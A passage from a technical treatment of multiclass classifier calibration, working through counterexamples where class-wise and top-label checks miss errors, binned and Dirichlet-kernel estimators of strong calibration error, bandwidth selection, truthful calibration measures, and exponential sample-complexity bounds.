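Performing all five checks still does not establish strong calibration. The three-class example in which Vaicenavicius and colleagues make every vector wrong has six equally common predictions:

| Prediction | True minus predicted | True proportions |
|---|---|---|
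| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.7, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0.3) |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |

Every prediction is off by 0.1 in total variation distance, so the average error is also 0.1. To check class-wise calibration, take one class and one probability, find the two predictions that give the class this probability, and average the true proportions. For example, class 1 receives 0.1 in the first two rows, where its true proportions are 0.2 and 0. All nine averages are correct:

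| Predicted probability | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1 | (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1 | (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1 |
| 0.3 | (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 | (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 | (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3 |
| 0.6 | (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 | (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 | (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 |

Class-wise calibration therefore holds exactly, which implies marginal calibration. The highest probability is always 0.6, and the bottom row shows that the classifier is right 60 percent of the time whichever class it favours, so top-label calibration holds, and therefore confidence calibration does too. Modal calibration also holds, because the labels have proportions (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) when the classifier favours class 1, and the corresponding proportions when it favours either of the other two classes.

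Some stricter checks also fail to reveal the error. Gupta and Ramdas define top-K-label calibration, which extends top-label calibration to the second most likely class, the third, and so on. In this example, the second-highest probability is always 0.3 and the lowest is always 0.1, and the table already shows that both are correct for every class. One could also take all predictions that give one class a particular probability and compare their average with the label distribution over all classes. When class 1 has probability 0.1, both are (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). The two agree for every choice of class and probability, because any two predictions that give a class the same probability have exactly opposite errors.

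The errors harm a user whose payoff depends on two classes at once. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the label is class 1, costs the user 1 if it is class 2, pays nothing if it is class 3, and has a fee of 0.1. Under the prediction (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the bet appears to be worth 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. But the true proportions are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so a user who accepts the bet loses 0.1 on average (0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1).

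The bet also appears favourable for (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where its calculated values are 0.4 and 0.2 and its actual values are 0.6 and 0. A user who accepts in all three cases expects to gain (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2)/6, or about 0.117 per input, but actually gains (−0.1 + 0.6 + 0)/6, or about 0.083. Accepting only for (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) would yield 0.1. The bet's value depends on g_1(X) − g_2(X), which is different for each of the six predictions. Grouping inputs by this difference is therefore the same as grouping them by the whole vector, and it reveals every error.

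### Sums of classes

Users often want the probability of a set of classes, such as the tumour grades that call for aggressive treatment. For a set S, write g_S(X) for the sum of the predicted probabilities of its members. Subset calibration requires

P(Y ∈ S | g_S(X)) = g_S(X) for every set S of classes.

Subset calibration implies class-wise calibration, because a single class is a set with one member. With three classes the converse is also true, because every set other than the empty set and the full set is either a single class or all classes but one. For instance, the predicted probability of "class 1 or class 2" is 1 − g_3(X), which is right if the predicted probability of class 3 is right. The six-prediction classifier is therefore also subset calibrated.

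The four-prediction classifier of Silva Filho and colleagues is subset calibrated for the same reason, but it is not confidence calibrated. Thus, strong calibration implies subset calibration, which implies class-wise calibration, but subset calibration does not imply top-label, confidence or modal calibration.

With four classes, class-wise calibration no longer guarantees that sums of class probabilities are calibrated. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose only animal classes are "cat" and "dog". To predict whether an image shows an animal, one would naturally add the two probabilities, but the sum can be far from calibrated even if each probability is calibrated. The following four equally common predictions give an example, with the classes in the order cat, dog, car, truck.

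| Prediction | True proportions | Animal, predicted | Animal, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The classifier gives cats probability 0.2 in the first two rows, where their true proportions are 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.4 in the last two, where the proportions are 0.3 and 0.5. Each prediction equals the average of the true proportions. The same is true for dogs (0.3 and 0.1 where the prediction is 0.2, and 0.3 and 0.5 where it is 0.4) and for cars and trucks (0.2 and 0.4 where the prediction is 0.3, and 0.2 and 0 where it is 0.1). The classifier is therefore class-wise calibrated, but its probability of an animal is wrong by 0.2 in every row. In three of the four rows, the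 predicted and true probabilities of an animal are on opposite sides of 0.5, so a user who acts whenever the classifier rates an animal as more likely than not would usually make the wrong decision.

The probabilities of cat and dog are both too low when they are equal and both too high when they differ. Someone who knows only the probability of cat cannot tell which case applies, and the two cases are equally common, so the errors average out. When the two probabilities are added, their errors add up too, because both are always wrong in the same direction.

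A classifier can be both class-wise and top-label calibrated and still give wrong probabilities for groups of classes. Resin and colleagues give an example with four classes, in which each of four predictions assigns probability 0.4 to a different class and 0.2 to each of the other three. The predicted probability of "class 1 or class 2" is therefore 0.6 in two cases and 0.4 in the other two, but the true proportion is 0.5 in all four, so the variation in the forecast for this pair is entirely error.

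### Calibration lenses

Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe such partial checks in a common framework. Each check uses a calibration lens, a function ψ that turns the label and the prediction into a new label Z = ψ(Y, g(X)). Every prediction v implies a forecast for Z: draw an imaginary label Y′ from the distribution v, and take the distribution of ψ(Y′, v). Call this derived forecast π(v). The classifier passes the check if

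P(Z = z | π(g(X))) = π_z(g(X)) for every value z of the new label.

This is the definition of strong calibration for a new classification problem. But the condition involves only the derived forecast, so the check pools all original predictions that lead to the same one. For the autonomous vehicle, a lens could merge "person" and "animal" into "creature". The predictions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) would both become a 60 percent chance of no creature and a 40 percent chance of a creature, so the check would pool them.

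| New label Z | Resulting condition |
|---|---|
| The original label | Strong calibration |
| Whether the label is class y, for each y in turn | Class-wise calibration |
| Whether the label is in S, for each set S in turn | Subset calibration |
| Whether the label is the favoured class | Confidence calibration |
| The favoured class, and whether the label is that class | Top-label calibration |
| The label's rank in the prediction, with all ranks below m merged | Calibration of the m highest probabilities |

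The new label for top-label calibration includes the favoured class, so the derived forecast shows which class that is. Top-label calibration therefore separates predictions that confidence calibration would pool.

A strongly calibrated classifier passes the check for every lens, but a lens can discard a lot of information, as the six-prediction classifier shows. Suppose the new label is the rank of the true class's predicted probability (highest, middle or lowest). All six predictions then become the same derived forecast, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which matches the true frequencies of the three ranks averaged over the six predictions. This lens keeps all three numbers but discards which class each belongs to, so the classifier passes.

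Lenses are useful when there are too many classes to estimate the whole calibration function. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups so they could plot the predictions in a triangle and mark the deviations with arrows. For LeNet, a small, early neural network, the deviations were small where predictions were frequent, which is consistent with calibration for those three groups. This result does not extend to other groupings, because merging classes differently can produce a large error that does not appear in any single class, as merging cats with dogs does in the animal example.

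Resin and colleagues organize the conditions differently. They choose a summary T of the prediction, such as the favoured class, and require the label distribution to equal the average prediction among inputs with the same value of T:

P(Y = y | T(g(X))) = E[g_y(X) | T(g(X))] for every class y.

The equation defines marginal calibration when T is constant and strong calibration when T is the whole vector. A more detailed summary gives a condition at least as strong, because averaging over the extra detail recovers the condition for the less detailed one. But checking each class separately is not enough to establish strong calibration. The six-prediction classifier satisfies the equation when T is the probability of any one of the three classes, yet it is not strongly calibrated.

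### Counting the equations

Counterexamples like these are common. For a fixed set of predictions, most calibration conditions are linear equations in the unknown true proportions. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, many sets of true proportions satisfy all the equations, but only one of them corresponds to strong calibration.

Resin and colleagues use this argument for a condition that combines all the predicted probabilities. For a given order of the classes, the predicted probabilities are laid end to end as segments of the interval from 0 to 1. Each input then contributes one point, drawn uniformly at random from the segment of its true class. The classifier is probabilistically calibrated for this order if the points are uniformly distributed over the whole interval. Strong calibration implies this condition because, for inputs with predicted probabilities v, the true class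 is y with probability v_y, which is also the length of the segment for y. Different orders give different checks, and a demanding version of the condition requires uniformity for all k! orders of the k classes.

Suppose every predicted probability is a positive multiple of 1/n, and the classifier outputs all such vectors equally often. There are C(n − 1, k − 1) of these vectors, where C denotes the binomial coefficient. Each has k − 1 unknown true proportions, since the last follows from the others. Probabilistic calibration gives at most n − 1 equations for each order, because it is enough to check the distribution at the points 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. Marginal calibration adds k more equations.

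With three classes and n = 9, there are 28 vectors and 56 unknowns, but at most 6 × 8 + 3 = 51 equations. Strong calibration is one solution, and because there are more unknowns than equations, a line of solutions passes through it. All predicted probabilities are positive, so after a short step along this line the true proportions are still positive and remain valid probabilities. The resulting classifier is marginally calibrated and probabilistically calibrated under every order, but not strongly calibrated. Such solutions exist for any number of classes k ≥ 3 if the grid is fine enough, because the number of unknowns grows like n to the power k − 1, while the number of equations grows only in proportion to n.

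The count of 51 is a generous upper limit, partly because reversing an order gives no new information. Resin and colleagues construct an example with n = 5 and six predictions. For one of these, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the true proportions are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The average error is 0.15 in total variation distance, but the classifier is class-wise calibrated and passes the uniformity check for all six orders. They suggest supplementing class-wise checks with uniformity checks for several random orders. This can reveal more errors, but even a perfect result for every order would not establish strong calibration.

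By the same count, class-wise calibration leaves most of the unknowns undetermined. On the grid with three classes and n = 9, each class has seven possible probabilities, which gives at most 21 equations for the 56 unknowns. The gap grows rapidly with more classes. For ten classes and n = 20, there are 92,378 vectors and 831,402 unknowns, but class-wise calibration gives at most 110 equations. Subset calibration gives at most 5,621, because there are 511 pairs of a set and its complement, each with 11 possible probabilities. Conditions such as decision calibration and projected smooth calibration use other combinations of the probabilities, chosen for what users do with them.

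With two classes, class-wise calibration is equivalent to strong calibration. The grid contains n − 1 vectors, (1/n, 1 − 1/n) and so on, and each has one unknown, the true proportion of class 1. Class-wise calibration gives one equation for each value of g_1(X), and each vector has a different value, so the equations determine every unknown. Top-label calibration is also equivalent to strong calibration here, because the favoured class and its probability determine the vector.

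This last equivalence depends on how one treats ties. Resin and colleagues compare the total probability of the set of tied classes with the set's frequency. For the forecast (0.5, 0.5), the set contains both classes, so its probability and frequency are both 1, whatever the labels are. Their statement that the two conditions coincide for two classes therefore needs an exception for exact ties. A rule that always picks one of the tied classes avoids this problem.

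Marginal, modal and confidence calibration are all weaker than strong calibration, even with two classes. For example, a forecaster might output (0.9, 0.1) for half of the inputs and (0.1, 0.9) for the other half, when both classes are equally common in each half. These forecasts are marginally calibrated, but every predicted probability is off by 0.4.

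## Estimating the error by binning or smoothing the simplex

No check on single probabilities can establish strong calibration, so measuring it requires estimating the calibration function r for whole vectors. A neural network rarely predicts the same vector v twice, so there is usually only one label from which to estimate r(v). Plug-in estimators therefore pool inputs with similar predictions, estimate r from the pooled labels, and calculate the average distance between that estimate and the predictions. The result depends heavily on how close predictions must be to be pooled.

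### Dividing the simplex into cells

The simplest plug-in estimator uses bins, or cells. Given n labelled inputs, the calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the simplex into cells.
2. For each cell i, find the share s_i of inputs whose predictions lie in it, their average prediction ḡ_i and their label proportions r̂_i.
3. Calculate the distance d(r̂_i, ḡ_i).
4. Add up the distances, weighting each cell by its share:

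estimated error = Σ_i s_i d(r̂_i, ḡ_i).

Suppose 50 of the vehicle's 1,000 images fall in one cell. Their average prediction is (0.62, 0.27, 0.11), and 28 of the images are empty, 15 show a person and 7 show an animal. The label proportions are (0.56, 0.30, 0.14). Their total variation distance from the average prediction is 0.06, so the cell contributes 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003 to the estimate. The calibration error that Guo and colleagues popularized in 2017 is calculated the same way, but uses only the highest predicted probability instead of the whole vector.

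Ten or twenty bins cover the whole range of a single probability, but the simplex needs many more. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are C(k + 9, 10) possible vectors for k classes, one for each way of dividing ten tenths among the classes. That makes 66 vectors for 3 classes, 92,378 for 10 classes and about 4.3 × 10¹³ for 100 classes. By comparison, the test set of CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, contains only 10,000 images.

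A step of 0.1 is also too coarse for 100 classes, where a uniform forecast gives each class only 0.01. With a step of 1/k, the number of vectors grows roughly like 4ᵏ, reaching about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ for 100 classes. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, wrote that strong calibration was "almost never used in practice" because it was hard to compute, and they compared estimators only for single probabilities. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, catalogued 82 metrics and noted that most work on them still concerns two classes.

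### Large cells hide errors and small cells invent them

The six-prediction classifier from the previous section has a true error of 0.1 in total variation distance. If one cell covers the whole simplex, the average prediction and the average label proportions are both (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the estimate is zero however much data there is. Three cells, one around each corner, also give an estimate of zero, because each contains the two predictions that favour the same class, such as (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), and their errors are exactly opposite. The estimate can recover the true value only if the partition puts these two predictions in different cells.

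Small cells have the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated, and a cell contains one input, with the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Its single label is a corner of the simplex. The total variation distance from the prediction to the corner is 0.4 for class 1, 0.7 for class 2 and 0.9 for class 3, so the average estimate is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54,

although the true error is zero. More labels per cell reduce this bias, but slowly:

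| Labels in the cell | Average estimate for a perfectly calibrated (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 |

Even with 100 labels in a cell, chance alone produces half the error of the six-prediction classifier. Putting 100 labels in each of 92,378 cells would require more than nine million labelled images, spread evenly across the cells.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10. They calculated the estimate for three neural networks, then again with labels drawn at random from the predictions themselves, a technique called consistency resampling. The second result is the estimate for a perfectly calibrated classifier with similar predictions. They used both cells of equal size and cells adapted to the data. They made the adapted cells by repeatedly splitting any cell that held more than about 1,000 predictions at the mean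 of the class probability with the greatest variance.

| Network | Cells | Estimated error | Estimate if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Equal size | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| LeNet | Adapted | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| DenseNet | Equal size | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| DenseNet | Adapted | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| ResNet | Equal size | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| ResNet | Adapted | 0.042 | 0.007 |

With cells of equal size, LeNet's estimated calibration error is almost four times DenseNet's, but nearly all of LeNet's estimate is due to chance. With adapted cells, DenseNet has the higher estimate. Chance contributes more to LeNet's estimate because LeNet is less accurate (73 percent against 93) and less certain, so its predictions are spread over more cells and the labels vary more within each cell.

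The bias therefore depends on the classifier, so comparing two classifiers by their estimates alone is risky. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an extreme example with two equally common classes, where the input fully determines the class. One classifier always predicts the right class with probability 1, and another always outputs (0.5, 0.5). Both are strongly calibrated, but with one cell and one data point, the estimated error is always 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

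### What more data can and cannot cure

Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove two theorems about the binned estimator, both for cells chosen without looking at the data. The first shows that the estimate converges to the true error if the sample grows without limit first and the largest cell then shrinks to a point. The theorem requires the distance to be suitably continuous and the calibration function r to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in the prediction changes r by at most a fixed multiple of that amount.

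The number of labels in every cell must go to infinity before the cells shrink. If the cells shrink first, each ends up with a single label, and the estimate for the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) stays near 0.54. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so we can't use it to work out how many labels are enough for a given accuracy.

The second theorem concerns cells that stay fixed as the sample grows. If the distance is convex, as the common ones are, the estimate converges to a value no greater than the true error, because the distance between two averages cannot exceed the average distance (Jensen's inequality). The estimator compares averages within each cell, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

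Binning does not lower the average total variation distance if, within each cell, the errors for each class all have the same sign. The squared Euclidean distance requires a stronger condition, that the residual r(v) − v is constant within each cell. Suppose half the inputs in a cell have the residual (0.1, −0.1, 0) and half have (0.3, −0.3, 0). The average total variation distance and its binned estimate are both 0.2. The average squared distance is 0.10, but its binned estimate is 0.08.

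Using a large test set with a small, fixed number of bins, as is common, can therefore make a classifier look better calibrated than it is. Vaicenavicius and colleagues warn that this could endanger safety. But a binned estimate from a finite sample is not a reliable lower bound on the true error. In their two-class simulations, the estimates were almost always too high for calibrated models and erred in both directions for a badly miscalibrated one.

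Reliability diagrams involve the same compromise. Silva Filho and colleagues redrew the 123 rain forecasts from 1920 with fewer bins. The diagram with five bins still shows that the higher forecasts were about 10 percent too low, but the one with two bins loses most of that detail.

### Arrows on a triangle

In 2019, Vaicenavicius and colleagues also proposed plotting the deviations instead of reducing them to one number. For three classes, they divided the triangle into cells and drew an arrow in each from the average prediction to the observed label proportions, using colours to show how many predictions each cell contained. For example, if the classifier predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the true proportions are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the arrow runs parallel to the edge between "person" and "animal" and points towards "animal". Plotting only two of the classes on ordinary axes would make the picture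 depend on which class was dropped.

For four classes the simplex is a tetrahedron, which can still be plotted in three dimensions. With five or more classes the whole simplex can't be drawn, so they merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into three groups by label number, which put airplanes, cars and birds together. The diagrams gave less evidence of calibration for DenseNet and ResNet than for LeNet, which agrees with the resampled estimates above.

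The arrows are subject to the same biases as the cells. A long arrow in a cell with few predictions may be due to chance, and the published diagrams omit error bars because they would have made the plots too crowded. Large cells can also make arrows disappear. For the six-prediction classifier, a triangle with one cell per corner would show no arrows.

### Smoothing with Dirichlet kernels

Cells have sharp boundaries. Two nearly equal predictions on either side of a boundary contribute nothing to each other's estimate, while two at opposite ends of a cell count as identical. A kernel estimator avoids this by averaging over all inputs and giving more weight to those with similar predictions. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, developed one for strong calibration. For input x_j, it estimates the label proportions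 as

r̂_j = Σ_{i≠j} K(g(x_j); g(x_i)) e_{y_i} / Σ_{i≠j} K(g(x_j); g(x_i)),

where K is the kernel, or weight function, and e_{y_i} is the one-hot label of input x_i. The estimated error is the average distance between r̂_j and g(x_j) over all inputs. The sums leave out input j because its own label would pull r̂_j towards itself.

The kernel is the density of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions on the simplex. An input with prediction u receives, in the estimate at v, the weight

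K(v; u) = c(u) · v_1^(u_1/h) · … · v_k^(u_k/h),

where c(u) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. For a given u, this weight is greatest at v = u. The bandwidth h determines how quickly it falls away from there.

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With h = 0.1, a neighbour with the prediction (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) gets 75 percent of the weight of one whose prediction is v, and a neighbour at (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) gets about 0.01 percent. With h = 0.01, the first neighbour's weight drops to 9 percent.

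Dirichlet kernels suit the simplex because they put no weight outside it. This matters for neural networks, whose predictions tend to cluster near its edges. Posocco and Bonnefoy used an ordinary kernel for single probabilities, so they had to mirror the data at 0 and 1, which they note introduces a slight bias.

Popordanoska and colleagues compared their kernel estimator with binning on artificial data for which the true error is known. They drew vectors from the simplex, sharpened them to resemble a network's outputs, and used each vector as the class probabilities for drawing a label, which gives a perfectly calibrated classifier. They then sharpened the vectors again without changing the labels, which makes the predictions overconfident by a known amount. With 4 and with 8 classes, the kernel estimate converged to the true error. The binned estimate was still poor with 20,000 points.

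They also prove that the kernel estimator is consistent, meaning it converges to the true error as the sample grows, if the density of the predictions is Lipschitz continuous over the simplex and the bandwidth shrinks to zero. A network that puts most of its predictions very close to the corners may not meet the first condition. The estimator compares every input with every other, so the amount of computation grows with n². The estimate is differentiable, so developers can add it to a training loss.

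The paper gives a convergence rate of n to the power −1/2, which does not include the number of classes, but this rate comes from a theorem about averages over pairs of data points that treats the kernel as fixed. With a fixed bandwidth, the estimate converges to the error calculated from a smoothed version of r. Removing the smoothing requires a smaller bandwidth, which leaves each estimate with fewer neighbours. With many classes, the sample must grow enormously to replace them, and no estimator can avoid this curse of dimensionality in general.

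### Choosing the bandwidth

If the bandwidth is so small that each estimate relies on a single neighbour, the estimated error for the perfectly calibrated prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) again averages 0.54. A very large bandwidth gives all inputs almost equal weight, so r̂_j is close to the overall class frequencies for every j. The estimator compares r̂_j with the individual prediction g(x_j), whereas binning with a very large cell uses the average prediction. For the six-prediction classifier, every r̂_j would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the estimated error would be 0.267, the same as if the classifier were perfectly calibrated. In this example, both extremes overestimate the error.

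Popordanoska and colleagues chose the bandwidth by maximum likelihood. For each candidate h, they estimated the density at each prediction from the other predictions, and they kept the h that gave the highest likelihood. This procedure doesn't use the labels, so it finds a good bandwidth for describing where the predictions lie, which may not be a good one for estimating r.

Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, found that maximum likelihood tends to select bandwidths that are much too small. The estimated calibration function then has sharp spikes that follow individual labels. This noise does not average out, because squaring turns it into a positive bias. If r̂_j is correct on average, then

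E‖r̂_j − g(x_j)‖² = ‖r(g(x_j)) − g(x_j)‖² + variance of r̂_j.

For a calibrated prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and m equally weighted neighbours, the variance is 0.54/m. With ten neighbours, the estimated squared error therefore averages 0.054, although the true error is zero.

Their alternative, Risk Alignment, uses the decomposition of the Brier score into calibration error and refinement, which is uncertainty minus resolution. Putting r̂_j in the place of r gives a reconstructed score for each input:

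‖r̂_j − g(x_j)‖² + (1 − ‖r̂_j‖²) = 1 + ‖g(x_j)‖² − 2 r̂_j · g(x_j).

The squares of r̂_j cancel, so the variance that inflates the calibration term lowers the refinement term by the same amount. The observed Brier score for the input is 1 + ‖g(x_j)‖² − 2g_{y_j}(x_j). Risk Alignment selects the bandwidth for which the reconstructed and observed scores differ least, for instance in the sum of squared differences. In effect, it checks how well the neighbours' labels predict the probability the classifier gave to the true class. A spiky r̂ predicts this probability badly, so Risk Alignment favours wider bandwidths than maximum likelihood does.

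Zhou and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 4, 8, 16 and 32 classes and up to 20,000 samples. For strong calibration, it was more accurate than maximum likelihood and far more accurate than binning. But as the number of classes grew, all the kernel-density estimates became less reliable and began to do worse than kernel ridge regression, which fits r by penalized regression and requires computation that grows with n³.

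Their results on real data are harder to interpret because the true error is unknown. As a substitute, they applied the best estimators from the artificial experiments to the largest available dataset. For class-wise calibration, the best estimator was Risk Alignment itself, which gives the method an advantage in the comparison. They did not attempt to estimate the strong calibration error for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because they considered it statistically prohibitive.

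### When a constant forecast beats the truth

Calibration estimates can also rank a worse forecaster above a better one. The true probabilities and the base-rate forecast both have zero calibration error in an infinite population, but in a finite sample the estimated error is usually larger for the true probabilities.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) illustrates this with two classes. Each person in a sample has a different true probability, drawn uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports these true probabilities never repeats a prediction, so grouping identical predictions leaves one label in each group. The forecaster's estimated error is at least 1/3, and on average about 0.48. A second forecaster says 0.5 for everyone, which puts all the labels in a single group. With 10,000 people, this forecaster's estimated error is about 0.004 on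 average. A forecaster who always says 0.51 is miscalibrated, but still has an estimated error of only about 0.01.

Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the honest predictions spread over m bins, their estimated error is of order √(m/n), while the constant forecast uses one bin and has an estimated error of order 1/√n. With 100 bins, the honest forecaster's estimated error is about ten times larger. The simplex has far more cells over which honest predictions can spread.

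Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the two-class measures then known, replacing every prediction by the average prediction never increases the error, whatever the labels are. For the binned estimator on the simplex, this follows from the inequality behind the second theorem above. The replacement puts all the predictions in a single cell, where the error is the distance between the average prediction and the average label. This distance cannot exceed the average distance over many cells. If a hospital judged a doctor by such a measure, the doctor would have a reason to report something other than their real assessment.

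A measure is truthful if, for independent labels, predicting the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected error. Haghtalab and colleagues introduced the term in 2024. The Brier score is truthful, but it is not a calibration measure, because it stays above zero for a calibrated forecaster whenever the labels are uncertain. As the sample grows, a calibration measure should approach zero for calibrated forecasts but not for miscalibrated ones.

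Hartline and colleagues traced the problem to a division. The usual binned squared error is

Σ_B (1/(n|B|)) (Σ_{t∈B} (p_t − y_t))²,

where p_t is the prediction for person t, y_t is the label (0 or 1) and |B| is the number of people in bin B. If the predictions are the true probabilities, the expected square for a bin is the sum of the label variances p_t(1 − p_t), because the variances of independent labels add up. Dividing by |B| gives each bin roughly the same expected contribution, so using more bins costs more. With 100 people whose true probabilities are all close to 0.5, one bin gives an expected error of 0.0025 and ten bins give 0.025.

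They solve this by dividing by n² instead of n|B|. The expected error of the true probabilities is then 0.0025 for any number of bins, so a forecaster gains nothing by merging bins. Any other forecast has the same expected error plus a nonnegative penalty for its bias in each bin. This makes the measure truthful, but whether it also detects miscalibration depends on the bins.

The main version, averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the predictions into two bins at a boundary and averages the resulting error uniformly over all boundaries between 0 and 1. It approaches zero only for calibrated forecasts, and sorting the predictions makes it quick to compute. Another version uses bins with equal numbers of predictions.

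The argument requires independent labels that arrive together, so it doesn't apply if a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next prediction. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that taking the worst case over all proper scores gives an untruthful measure, even though each score is truthful by itself. Under this measure, some forecaster's error stays bounded while the truthful forecaster's error grows at least like the square root of the number of predictions. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) defines the truthful strategy as reporting the probability of the next outcome given all earlier ones, and defines approximate truthfulness with an additive or multiplicative allowance.

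Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, extended the idea to more than two classes by calculating a truthful two-class measure for each class and averaging the results. The average is also truthful, because the true probabilities minimize every term. Applying the same measure only to the highest predicted probability is not truthful, because a forecaster can choose which class to favour.

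In one example, the input points to one of k classes. The label is that class with probability 1 − ε and the next class in order otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the highest-probability version of the error has an expected value of 0.09/n for the true probabilities and 0.0099/n for a uniform forecast of 0.01 per class. The class-wise version has an expected value of 0.0018/n for the true probabilities and 0.0099/n for the uniform forecast.

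Lu and colleagues also followed image classifiers through training on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. With the usual binned error for the highest probability, the versions with lower logarithmic loss appeared better calibrated with 2,000 bins and worse calibrated with 20. The truthful measure ranked them more consistently, partly because more informative predictions also lower it. For a calibrated classifier, the measure's expected value is the expected Brier score divided by kn, which vanishes as n grows.

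Their measure tests class-wise calibration, so the six-prediction classifier would pass it in a large sample. The variance argument also works for whole vectors, though. If we add up the residuals g(x_t) − e_{y_t} in each cell of the simplex, square the length of each total, add these squares and divide by n², the true probabilities again minimize the expected value.

But the cells must still be small enough to separate opposite errors, and smaller cells make the calibration error harder to distinguish from random variation in the labels. With n inputs spread equally over L cells, a squared error of 0.02 in a cell adds only 0.02/L to the estimate, while random variation adds roughly 0.5/n. With 92,378 cells, the random part is larger until the sample exceeds two million inputs.

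## Why testing can need exponentially many samples

Binned and kernel estimates of the strong calibration error both need far more data as the number of classes grows. No estimator can avoid this in general. Gopalan and colleagues proved this even for the easier task of distinguishing strongly calibrated classifiers from those that are far from calibrated.

A test for this task receives n independent pairs (g(X), Y) and either accepts or rejects the classifier. It must accept every strongly calibrated classifier with probability at least 2/3, and reject every classifier at distance α or more from calibration with probability at least 2/3. For classifiers in between, either answer will do. If the number of classes k is large enough, every such test needs at least

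n ≥ (c/α)^((k − 1)/2)

samples, where c is a positive constant that depends on neither k nor α. If α = c/4, for example, the bound doubles with each additional class and reaches about 10¹² at 41 classes.

Researchers already knew that conditioning on the whole vector takes many samples. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) put the number at 1/α to a power proportional to the number of classes. The 2024 theorem adds that the number of samples remains exponential even if the test may overlook every small error.

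### Distance to calibration

The average L1 distance between g(X) and r(g(X)) can change abruptly when the predictions barely change. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs (0.501, 0.499) for half of the inputs, all of which belong to class 1, and (0.499, 0.501) for the other half, all of which belong to class 2. The average distance is 0.998. Changing every prediction to (0.5, 0.5) moves each probability by 0.001 and reduces the distance to zero.

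Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran therefore proposed a different measure for two classes in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022): how far one has to move the predictions to make them calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.002. Gopalan and colleagues extended one version of it to k classes. Replace each prediction g(X) by a new vector U, chosen so that P(Y = y | U) = U_y for every class y. The distance to calibration is the smallest achievable value of

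E‖U − g(X)‖₁.

One allowed choice is U = r(g(X)), so the distance is at most the average L1 error. A classifier that is far from calibration therefore has a large average error, and the lower bound also applies to tests that must reject every classifier with an average L1 error of α or more.

The new vector U may depend on the label as well as the prediction, which can make the distance to calibration surprisingly small. Suppose 500 inputs receive a probability of 0.45 for class 1 and 275 of them belong to it, while another 500 receive 0.55 and 225 belong to it. If we swap the predictions of 50 class-1 inputs from the first group with those of 50 class-2 inputs from the second, then 225 of the 500 inputs at 0.45 and 275 of the 500 at 0.55 belong to class 1, so the predictions are calibrated. The swap changes 100 of the 1,000 predictions, each by an L1 distance of 0.2, so the distance to calibration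 is at most 0.02.

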